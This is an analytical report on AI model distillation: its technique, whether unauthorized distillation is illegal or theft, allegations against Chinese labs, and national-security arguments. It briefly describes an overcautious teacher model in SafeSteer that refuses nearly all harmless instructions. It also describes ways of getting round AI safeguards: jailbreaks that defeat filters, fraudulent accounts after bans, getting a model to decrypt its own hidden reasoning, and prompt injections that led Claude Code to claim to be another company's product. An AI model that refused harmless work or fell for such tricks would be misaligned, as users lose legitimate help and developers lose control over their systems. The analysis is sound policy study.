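The model's refusals are harder to classify. A safety filter is a technical barrier, and someone who gets around it receives an answer that the company meant to withhold. But the filter blocks requests based on their content, not on who makes them, so it seems more like a rule on use enforced by software than a password. The argument for treating it as an access barrier is stronger when a jailbreak exposes stored text that the company keeps from all customers, such as the hidden instructions it gives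 the model.

In the table below, "settled" means that *Van Buren* answers the question fairly directly, whether or not a court has ruled in a case about a language model.

| Act | Contract | CFAA | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a forbidden question from one's own account | Breach where the terms ban the topic or the bypassing of safeguards | Not a crime merely because the terms forbid it | Mostly settled; open if the question defeats a filter and reveals hidden data |
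| Training a small model on the answers | Breach at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google if the model competes; at SpaceXSI, business customers need permission for any model; allowed by DeepSeek | Not a crime if the account was valid, because the training happens after access | Settled |
| Opening a second account after a ban | Breach at SpaceXSI, which excludes anyone it has removed; DeepSeek can prohibit re-registration | Possibly a crime, because the owner has withdrawn permission | Not settled; *Power Ventures* points toward liability |
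| Using a false identity | Breach at OpenAI and SpaceXSI, which require accurate registration details | Not a crime merely because the terms forbid it, under *Sandvig*; possibly one if it defeats an identity check, and more likely with a real person's credentials | Partly settled |

The contract column is also uncertain, because none of these cases decides whether a court would enforce a ban on competing models. Under criminal law, companies can change the answer by changing their service. Anthropic already reserves the right to verify customers' identities. If it checked documents before opening each account, a forged passport would look much more like the stolen credentials in *Cuomo* than an invented name on a sign-up form does.

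A company suing under the CFAA must also normally show at least $5,000 in losses, and the *Van Buren* majority read the statute's definition of loss as concerned with technological harm, such as corrupted files. The cost of investigating fake accounts might qualify, but revenue lost to a cheaper competitor, often the larger injury, probably wouldn't.

The uncertainty about second accounts also affects researchers. Suppose an academic is testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and an automatic filter closes the account halfway through. Opening another account to finish the study raises much the same legal question as a competing laboratory's return after a ban, since the CFAA's basic access offense has no exception for good motives. Unless the company has promised a safe harbor, the academic can only appeal to the company or rely on a prosecutor's discretion.

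## Distillation: a training method and an accusation

A competing laboratory that keeps returning after a ban wants to train on a model's answers. Companies first used this technique, called distillation, on their own models to make them cheap enough to run.

### Teacher and student

The most accurate systems are often too slow or expensive to offer to large numbers of users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small model, now called the student, to imitate a large one, now called the teacher. The idea was already about ten years old. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, lists earlier names such as "model compression" and "mimicking models", and credits Hinton and colleagues with the term "knowledge distillation".

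In distillation, a student model can learn from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to wrong answers as well as the right one. An image classifier that recognizes a picture of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". From these probabilities, the student can learn that cars look more like trucks than like vegetables, which it could not learn from the correct label alone.

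Numbers that small hardly affect training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called temperature. A network first gives each category i a raw score z_i, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. If the scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, the probabilities at T = 1 are 99.75, 0.25 and 0.005 percent. At T = 5, they are about 70, 21 and 9 percent, so all three now influence the student.

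Training pushes the student to match the teacher's softened probabilities and, where the trainers know the correct answers, to get those right too. It does this by minimizing a weighted sum:

Loss = a × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − a) × H(y, q′)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the high temperature, q′ is the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1, and y is the correct answer. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i ln q_i, a measure of mismatch that is smallest when q equals p. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the correct answers had much less weight than the teacher's probabilities. They included the factor T² because a high temperature reduces the teacher's influence on the student by a factor of roughly T².

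They tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When they trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected a single setting, the student recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, although it had never been trained on one. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. A teacher's answers can therefore pass on abilities that the student couldn't learn from its own examples alone, which makes those answers valuable to a competitor.

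In a speech-recognition experiment, Google researchers trained a single network to capture more than 80 percent of the accuracy gained by averaging ten networks. They started from a slightly outdated version of the model behind Android voice search. Google was copying its own system, so it needed no one's permission. It still does this with Gemini, distilling the smaller Flash models from larger Gemini models.

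### The wider sense

An outsider usually can't apply this method in full, because a chatbot returns text instead of a probability for every possible token. People now use "distillation" for almost any way of improving one model with another's output. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the methods into four:

- In synthetic data generation, a developer asks the stronger model for problems, scenarios and answers, and trains on them.
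- In chain-of-thought extraction, the developer collects the model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its answers.
- In data cleaning, the stronger model removes errors, duplicates and poor material from a training set.
- In reward modeling, the stronger model grades the student's attempts at a task, and the student learns from the grades.

These methods copy very different amounts from the teacher. A student model trained on the teacher's written answers imitates its text directly, while one trained on the teacher's grades may never see a sentence the teacher wrote.

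### What distillation isn't

Stealing a model means obtaining the file that contains its weights. Helen Toner, who leads a security research center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that this file is likely several terabytes for the leading models. She also said that distillation can't be used to steal a model wholesale. Someone with the file could run the model, change it and build on it without the original team or training budget. A distiller gets only training material, and still needs a model to train, computing power and people who know how to train it.

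Extracting a model's parameters is different from distilling it. Carlini and colleagues recovered parameter values from the last layer of OpenAI's models and could check them against the originals. A distilled student has its own parameters and may be a different size from its teacher, so only their behavior can be compared.

Developers can also train on a model's output unintentionally, because people post chatbots' answers online and large web scrapes collect some of them. These developers have not queried the chatbot and may not have accepted its terms. A model that sounds like ChatGPT may have learned to do so from public web pages, so account records are better evidence of deliberate distillation. Anthropic, for example, says it traced campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, details attached to the requests and information from industry partners.

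### How the accusation developed

For years, researchers used the phrase "distillation attack" with a different meaning: an attack on a model's watermark, a secret mark that owners build into a model so that they can later prove it is theirs. In *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, Yang, Dang and Chang (2019) found that distilling a marked model produced a new one that had learned the useful task but not the mark. Distillation could remove every existing kind of watermark they tested with almost no loss of accuracy, so they designed one that was harder to remove. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) still uses the phrase in this sense.

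In March 2023 a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that it had trained on about 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. Companies now complain about this kind of training, but the group published its method. It restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms banned the development of competing models.

The dispute became international after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. According to OODA Loop's summary of Bloomberg reporting, OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorization. Both companies claimed that R1 had learned partly from ChatGPT, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

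OpenAI took the complaint to Congress on February 12, 2026, in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work and, as Taipei Times (2026) reports, of using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade its defenses. OpenAI conceded that distillation has legitimate uses but said it did not allow its outputs to be used to create "imitation frontier AI models", in a passage quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The memo also accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs "in programmatic ways", according to Just Security. This proves little, since an API exists so that customers' code can collect outputs. The more serious charge was that the employees got around access restrictions by sending requests through third parties that hid the requests' source.

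Google used stronger words the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) treated "model extraction" and "distillation attacks" as the same thing and described them as a method of intellectual property theft. It acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses and noted that Google's cloud business sells it as a service, but objected to distilling Gemini without permission. It attributed the unauthorized attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and reported no direct attacks on Gemini by the government-backed hacking groups that Google's analysts track. It also said that distillation doesn't usually threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services, the three things that computer security traditionally protects. The risk it described falls on the companies that develop and sell models.

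Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on February 23 and named three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" that competitors can also use illicitly. It wrote that "the pattern" distinguishes an attack from normal use, with large numbers of repetitive requests concentrated on the abilities most valuable for training.

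This is a good way to detect distillation but a poor definition of an attack, because a university building a public data set or running a large benchmark might also send thousands of similar requests about one skill. Anthropic's accusation was stronger because it also alleged fraudulent accounts and evasion of its ban on customers in China. By October, the company had moved to a definition based on permission. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes the attacks as "covert, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy a model's capabilities without its developers' authorization.

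The US government has drawn a similar line. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation a "legitimate and useful technique" but described the Chinese companies' use of it as "malicious". Because even the accusers accept that the technique is legitimate, the accusation depends on words such as "malicious", "illicit" and "attack", which headlines and bills can easily leave out.

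### "Jailbreaking or abuse"

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), objects to the term for this reason. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" that will associate a technique academics and small companies depend on with the misconduct of a few laboratories. He compares this to how people came to call both open-source and open-weight models "open". He argues that people who influence policy without knowing the details are stuck with the words they have heard.

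Lambert doesn't defend what the Chinese companies allegedly did. He thinks nobody should be able to get information that a developer meant to hide, such as reasoning traces, and he wants American companies to be able to sell access without losing their intellectual property. But he thinks the wrong lies in jailbreaking, hacking, and pretending to be someone else, so he would call it "jailbreaking or abuse". He says ordinary distillation through an API has always been a gray area because the companies' terms forbid using it to build competing models, but the companies have largely not enforced them.

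Google's analysts named the attack after knowledge distillation because attackers use that technique to transfer a model's abilities to a new model. Anthropic's evidence suggests a better reason for the name. Its example of a suspicious prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which any customer might do and which is not a jailbreak. The complaint makes sense only because hundreds of coordinated accounts were sending versions of the prompt to gather training data.

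"Jailbreaking" is therefore too narrow. It may cover Moonshot's alleged attempts to extract Claude's reasoning traces, but MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three, mostly concerned coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's alleged technique falls somewhere between the two. Its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. This produces useful training material, but the text is new and need not match the hidden trace. "Abuse" covers all three campaigns but gives little information about what happened.

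The term "unauthorized distillation" avoids both problems because it specifies the technique and what was wrong with using it. But the company decides what it authorizes, so if its contract has broad enough restrictions, a student's homework project could count as unauthorized distillation.

### Is it theft?

Sokhansanj considers the accusation of theft under each of the main kinds of intellectual property, starting with copyright. A distiller never sees a model's software code and so can't copy it. The distiller could copy only the model's answers, but under US law an AI system can't be an author, and AI-generated text is protected only where a person contributed enough to it. Copyright in the answers would let AI companies control text they didn't write. Several companies' contracts also assign the answers to the customer.

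Patent law doesn't fit distillation any better. Training on a model's answers doesn't by itself carry out a patented method, and the leading companies haven't claimed that it does.

Trade secret law is the most plausible basis for a claim against a distiller. A company must make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and AI companies guard their weights, training methods and data. But they sell their models' answers to anyone with an account, so Sokhansanj finds it hard to see what secret a distiller has taken. In an ordinary trade secret case, a jury in January 2026 found Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, guilty of taking large amounts of confidential information from inside the company, much of it about its AI chips.

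The best precedent for the companies is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, from the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Compulife's database generated life insurance quotes that the public could look up online. The defendants allegedly used automated scraping to collect enough of the database to compete with Compulife. The court allowed the trade-secret claim to proceed. By analogy, each of a model's answers may be public, but millions of them together may reveal something no ordinary customer could learn.

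Sokhansanj replies that *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code, and that distillation cases involve neither. A distiller gets the same kind of answers as a legitimate user, however many it collects. A trade-secret claim requires both a secret and an improper way of acquiring it. US law counts misrepresentation as improper, so using false accounts might meet the second requirement, but it doesn't make a public answer secret.

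Toner suggests that distillation could count as improper acquisition of trade secrets to the extent that it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. The secret would then be the data set behind the answers, much as in *Compulife*. This would be hard to prove, because a company would have to show that the distiller's collection resembled its own data, not merely that both produced capable models.

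The other answer concerns hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full nonpublic reasoning traces, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI listed the extraction of reasoning among the Chinese companies' tactics and said that MiniMax had distilled reasoning from Claude and Gemini models. That weakens his factual point, though how much depends on what the companies obtained. A model's actual hidden trace could be a secret, but an explanation the model wrote on request probably isn't, because any customer can ask for one.

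People may also mean "theft" in a moral sense, since the distiller benefits from research that someone else paid for. But competitors legally benefit from each other's work in many ways, and American trade-secret law generally lets a company take apart a rival's product to see how it works. Sokhansanj warns that if every breach of a company's terms counts as theft, the concept has no limit. Distilling from a model's ordinary answers doesn't seem to be theft under current law, but accusations of fraud and breach of contract don't depend on whether it is.

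### Four hard cases

The labels are easiest to apply to the campaigns that Anthropic described, in which foreign competitors allegedly used false accounts on a huge scale. Other cases have only some of these features. The table applies four tests: Google's (permission), Anthropic's October test (permission, secrecy and scale), CNAS's (unauthorized access at scale on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction) and Lambert's (the means used).

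| Case | Did the teacher's owner forbid it? | Covert and large-scale? | For a foreign adversary? | Jailbreaks or false identities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns against Claude, as alleged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI distilling OpenAI's models | Yes, unless OpenAI made an exception | Not publicly known | No | No public evidence |
| Olmo, trained partly on closed models' output | Depends on whether Olmo competes with them | No | No | None reported |
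| Nemotron, trained on Chinese open-weight models' output | Not if their licenses allow it | No | No | None needed |
| A model trained on data cleaned by a GPT-derived model | Doubtful | No | No | None needed |

When OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk in court on whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." According to TechRound, he later added that it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. Validation could mean comparing two models' scores, which isn't distillation, or training one model on another's judgments, which is distillation in the wider sense. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) describes the practice as common but less and less accepted.

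If xAI trained a competing model on OpenAI's answers without permission, it did what Google's analysts call an attack. CNAS's definition of "adversarial distillation" excludes this only because xAI is American. A definition limited to foreign adversaries may make sense for national-security policy, but it can't explain why the act itself is wrong.

Ai2's Olmo models are distilled from a mixture of open and closed models, according to Lambert, who helped build them. CNAS cites Olmo 3 as an example of legitimate distillation, and Toner told the Senate that people largely accept distillation by outside researchers who aren't trying to compete commercially. But the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google terms compared earlier have no general exception for research, and a company can download an open model and sell services based on it, whatever the model's makers intended. Olmo's good standing therefore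 seems to rest more on custom than on written permission, and the three developers could stop tolerating such distillation at any time.

Distillation also happens in the other direction. Lambert writes that Nvidia's Nemotron models, which are American, are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so Nvidia didn't need an account or a way around a filter. It could even use the teacher's full output probabilities, as Hinton and colleagues did.

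But Nemotron also shows why it matters whether distillation is called theft. The US agencies allege that several Chinese companies trained their models on the output of Claude, GPT and Gemini. If any of those Chinese models were among Nemotron's teachers, some of what it learned may have come from American companies that never agreed to it. Nvidia might then seem to be using stolen goods if the original distillation was theft, but if it was a breach of contract, only the company that broke the contract is at fault.

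Lambert's last example has more steps. Developers use a GPT model to produce the initial training data for a small, specialized model such as olmOCR, which converts PDF files into clean text. They then run a large collection of documents through the small model and train a new language model, often from scratch, on the output. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT.

The small model is clearly distilled, since it learned to reproduce GPT's output. The new model is harder to classify. CNAS counts data cleaning as a method of distillation, and GPT did influence the data through the small model. But human authors wrote the documents, and the small model only made them readable. A sensible limit is to call a model distilled only if it learns from the teacher's answers, reasoning or grades. Without a limit like this, "distilled" would describe almost any model whose training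 data had passed through another model, including many built by the companies that complain of attacks.

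## Is unauthorized distillation a national-security threat?

Breaking a contract to build a cheaper competitor harms a company, but it isn't obviously a danger to a country. To call unauthorized distillation a national-security threat takes a longer argument, with five premises:

1. Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale and used deception to do it.
2. The distillation passed on abilities that matter at the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models.
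3. The new models lost the safeguards of the models they learned from.
4. Military or surveillance agencies use the resulting abilities.
5. Distillation defeats the export controls meant to keep advanced chips out of China.

Anthropic made some version of all five premises in its February 2026 post. Together they support the conclusion in two ways. If premises 3 and 4 are true, a hostile government gets dangerous abilities without the safeguards. If premise 5 is true, China catches up despite American export policy, whether or not the safeguards survive. Both arguments depend on premise 2, because copying that barely improves a model can't do much harm to a country's security.

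### Scale and deception

Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for over 150,000, or about 1 percent. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of a larger campaign.

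Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign in progress, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so this is weaker evidence than the match Anthropic reports between the campaign's timing and MiniMax's public product plans.

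The false accounts don't prove distillation by themselves. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese programmer who only wanted help with code would also need a reseller or a false account. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The repetitive prompts are stronger evidence of distillation. Deception is easier to establish than distillation. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

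OpenAI's summer 2026 case involved far fewer messages but a more serious breach. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the company first saw low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it recorded 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By July 28, when OpenAI says it shut the operation down, it had found 15,000 such users. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI said the operators hadn't broken its encryption or reached stored conversations. The operators still obtained hidden reasoning of a kind that could count as a trade secret.

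OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot. It wasn't sure all the activity was connected, and published no technical evidence for the attribution, citing security.

| Accused company | Accuser | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Anthropic | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 |
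| MiniMax | Anthropic | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | 28.8 million in six weeks | 25,000 |
| Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | OpenAI | 16,000 in two days | 4,000, later 15,000 |

*China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* says that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI published evidence of systematic Chinese campaigns, but Google's analysts didn't single out China.

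The widest accusation comes from the September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, which alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among developers, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. MiniMax also used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

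### Problems in the advisory's lists

The agencies also listed the American models that each company had distilled, and some entries don't fit the dates. They wrote that DeepSeek drew on twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the release of V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, which is even after the period the agencies gave.

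A model can't be distilled before it exists. The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for the updated versions that DeepSeek released under those names during 2025. DeepSeek may well have distilled Claude Sonnet 4 for one of those. If so, most of the list isn't evidence about the original R1, whose low reported cost drew so much attention. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o are clearly old enough to have been distilled for it.

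One of the 18 entries on the Moonshot list is GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, so Moonshot needed no account to use it. The list also counts one Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana.

These errors don't clear either company. Moonshot's list still includes plenty of closed models after GPT-oss-20b is removed, and Anthropic drew its conclusions from its own account records. But the errors do suggest that the agencies compiled the lists from records of which models each company had used, without separating permitted from forbidden use or checking which data went into which product. The lists are therefore reasonable evidence that a company had access to certain models, but poor evidence of how it trained any particular model of its own.

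### Replies from the companies and Beijing

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop before the outlet published its July story about Kimi K3. DeepSeek has given the most detailed denial, though it concerns only OpenAI. Its researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written answers.

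The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied more forcefully in July 2026, after American officials reportedly considered sanctions. A spokesperson said the accusations lacked a factual and legal basis, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The spokesperson argued that Chinese models had come out around the same time as leading American ones and that some were already world-leading. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

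The argument from release dates is weak, because successful copying would also produce quick releases. The charge of a double standard is stronger. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early stages of refining its Inkling model. Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026) cites Nvidia's Nemotron as an example of models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

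However, Sequoia Capital points out that Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from an open model, which customers of GPT and Claude don't have. The ministry's comparison therefore shows that American companies also find distillation useful, but it doesn't address the allegation that Chinese companies used false accounts.

### How much distillation helps

The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company could distill on a large scale because it's cheap. The volume shows that the companies thought distillation was worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would have been without it.

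Lambert, the Ai2 researcher who objects to the term "distillation attack", tried to estimate the value of distillation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed that each exchange in Anthropic's February report contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax would then have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, mostly MiniMax, while his own team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3. Lambert concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he didn't consider it crucial, and he thought DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. On the same assumption, the Alibaba campaign, which was alleged later, would have produced another 290 to 720 billion tokens, which weakens any argument that the quantities were small.

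Lambert himself says that quantity is a crude measure. Researchers have often found that adding a strong teacher model's answers makes a student model worse. The effect also depends on the stage of training. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers usually give it worked examples to imitate (supervised fine-tuning). Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* argues that distillation mostly supplies the worked examples, and that reinforcement learning now accounts for a much larger share of final performance than it used to.

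*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, explains why another company's answers are a poor substitute for the model's own attempts at this later stage. The model learns from those attempts, which a program can check by running code or comparing answers. It needs some early successes to build on. Worked examples from a stronger model are an easy way to get it started, but a developer can also have the model attempt each problem many times and train it on the correct attempts.

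Suppose a model solves 1 percent of the problems in some field, so that finding one correct solution takes 100 attempts on average. If training on a teacher's examples raises the success rate to 20 percent, it takes five. Distillation then cuts the number of attempts by a factor of twenty, but the developer could have made the extra attempts instead. If the model never succeeds, more attempts won't help, and a teacher's answers may be the only quick way to get correct solutions. Lambert expects distillation to help most in this kind of situation, when a company moves into a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead.

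According to the Zyphra researcher, the R1 paper describes a version that learned to reason by the slower method, using reinforcement learning alone and no borrowed examples. That version was less efficient and behaved somewhat oddly, but it worked. This supports DeepSeek's position that it could build a reasoning model by itself, but doesn't show whether it did so for the released R1.

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports the best controlled comparison. The researchers trained an American base model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and it became better at financial reasoning. A second copy trained on the base model's own answers reached the same score, so answers from the stronger DeepSeek model gave no extra benefit on that task. The result covers one specialized field, so it doesn't show whether Claude's answers would help a large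 model with long programming tasks. The researchers also work for a company that sells specialized models.

The disagreement is sharpest over Moonshot's Kimi K3. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's recently released Fable model to develop it. He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between methods of access and avoid detection. CyberScoop reported that Kratsios didn't explain how the government reached this conclusion. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI also said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3.

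Lambert infers from the schedule, without inside knowledge of Moonshot's training, that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 because it came out too late to be a useful teacher. He also says Fable would be too expensive to use as a teacher during reinforcement learning. Both sides could be partly right if Moonshot collected Fable's answers but added them late, with little effect. Moonshot says K3 trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall.

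A delay at Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, better supports the agencies' position. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This suggests that distillation was useful to Z.AI, but the evidence is one anonymous source. That same month, Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match much larger models.

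Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts this pattern, arguing that completely blocking distillation would be a temporary setback, felt more by independent companies than by big technology firms with their own data. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think distillation's influence is plausibly significant. They compare distillation with other American sources of Chinese ability, such as smuggled chips and espionage, and single it out partly because companies could act against it.

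Many of these sources have a stake in the dispute. The companies making the accusations sell the models being copied, while Lambert builds open models with distilled data and Zyphra also distills. But no one in the dispute denies that distillation is useful. It saves money and time and can give a model a start in an unfamiliar field. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios wrote in an April 2026 White House memo that the copies didn't match the originals' full abilities but were similar and cheaper. This fairly modest claim describes a commercial problem more clearly than the loss of a technological lead.

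### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. The April memo went further and accused the distillers of deliberately removing security protocols. Several experiments are relevant to Anthropic's claim.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, a 2025 study, describes the clearest example. Researchers trained a copy of the open-weight LLaMA-3 8B to imitate a medical model called Meditron-7B. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the teacher, the student and the original LLaMA, and used a fourth model to judge the replies. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 33 requests, the original LLaMA to 23 and the student to 43. Distillation had removed much of LLaMA's original safety behavior without passing on the teacher's.

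This teacher is a poor stand-in for Claude, since it gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the requests. But *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same kind of loss across several families of models, even when the distilled tasks were harmless. The students became more useful but more willing to comply with harmful requests. The choice of prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's request, made the loss worse. All the experiments trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model and used automated judges for scoring, so the size of the effect in a full-scale training run is uncertain. In *DART* (2026), a study of how models handle questions about demographic groups, the student also learned its teacher's reasoning without the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe.

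The likely reason is that a teacher's ordinary answers, such as Claude's answers to programming questions, contain few refusals. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with a Chinese teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to China than on matched control questions. The student that learned finance from it showed no similar censorship. Distillation on a narrow subject seems as likely to lose the teacher's political restrictions as its safety rules.

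A developer can teach a student model to refuse harmful requests. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers adjusted a teacher until it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. Their student learned the safety behavior without the excessive refusals. However, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a safety gap between teacher and student can remain even when the student is being taught safety, and that a bigger or more capable teacher doesn't reliably close it.

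The premise is right that safeguards don't transfer by themselves, but "stripped" is misleading because a distilled model never contained Claude's safeguards. Some of them aren't in the model at all. Anthropic also detects misuse and closes accounts, which downloaded weights can't do. How safe a Chinese model is therefore depends largely on the safety training its developer adds afterward and on whether the developer publishes the weights. None of these experiments tested a product of the accused companies, so they can't show whether Kimi or GLM is less safe than it would have been without distillation.

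### Military and surveillance use

The fourth premise has the weakest evidence. Anthropic wrote that foreign companies "can" feed copied abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, which is a claim about what is possible. In its closest example of state use, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude for acceptable alternatives to sensitive questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these alternatives to train its own models to avoid such subjects. That would make a public chatbot's answers fit censorship rules more closely, but it isn't surveillance or warfare.

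SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (August 2026) covers an allegation that the distilled models power military AI applications. To prove this, an investigator would have to link a specific military system to a specific distilled model, then show that distillation improved the model in a way that matters for the system's task.

A more indirect version of the premise needs no deliberate transfer. Piyush Sharma, who runs the cybersecurity company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that copying a model that can reason about software weaknesses also copies that analytical skill. The same ability to understand code helps a programmer fix a flaw and an intruder exploit it. MiniMax's campaign concentrated on coding, so it could have transferred some of this ability whether or not the military was involved.

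Any government can use a distilled model once a company publishes its weights, which Anthropic warns multiplies the danger. But governments can also download open models from American companies, including OpenAI's GPT-oss. The added danger is the difference between the best distilled model and the best model a military could have obtained anyway. That difference could be large or nearly zero, depending on how much distillation improves a model.

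### Chip controls

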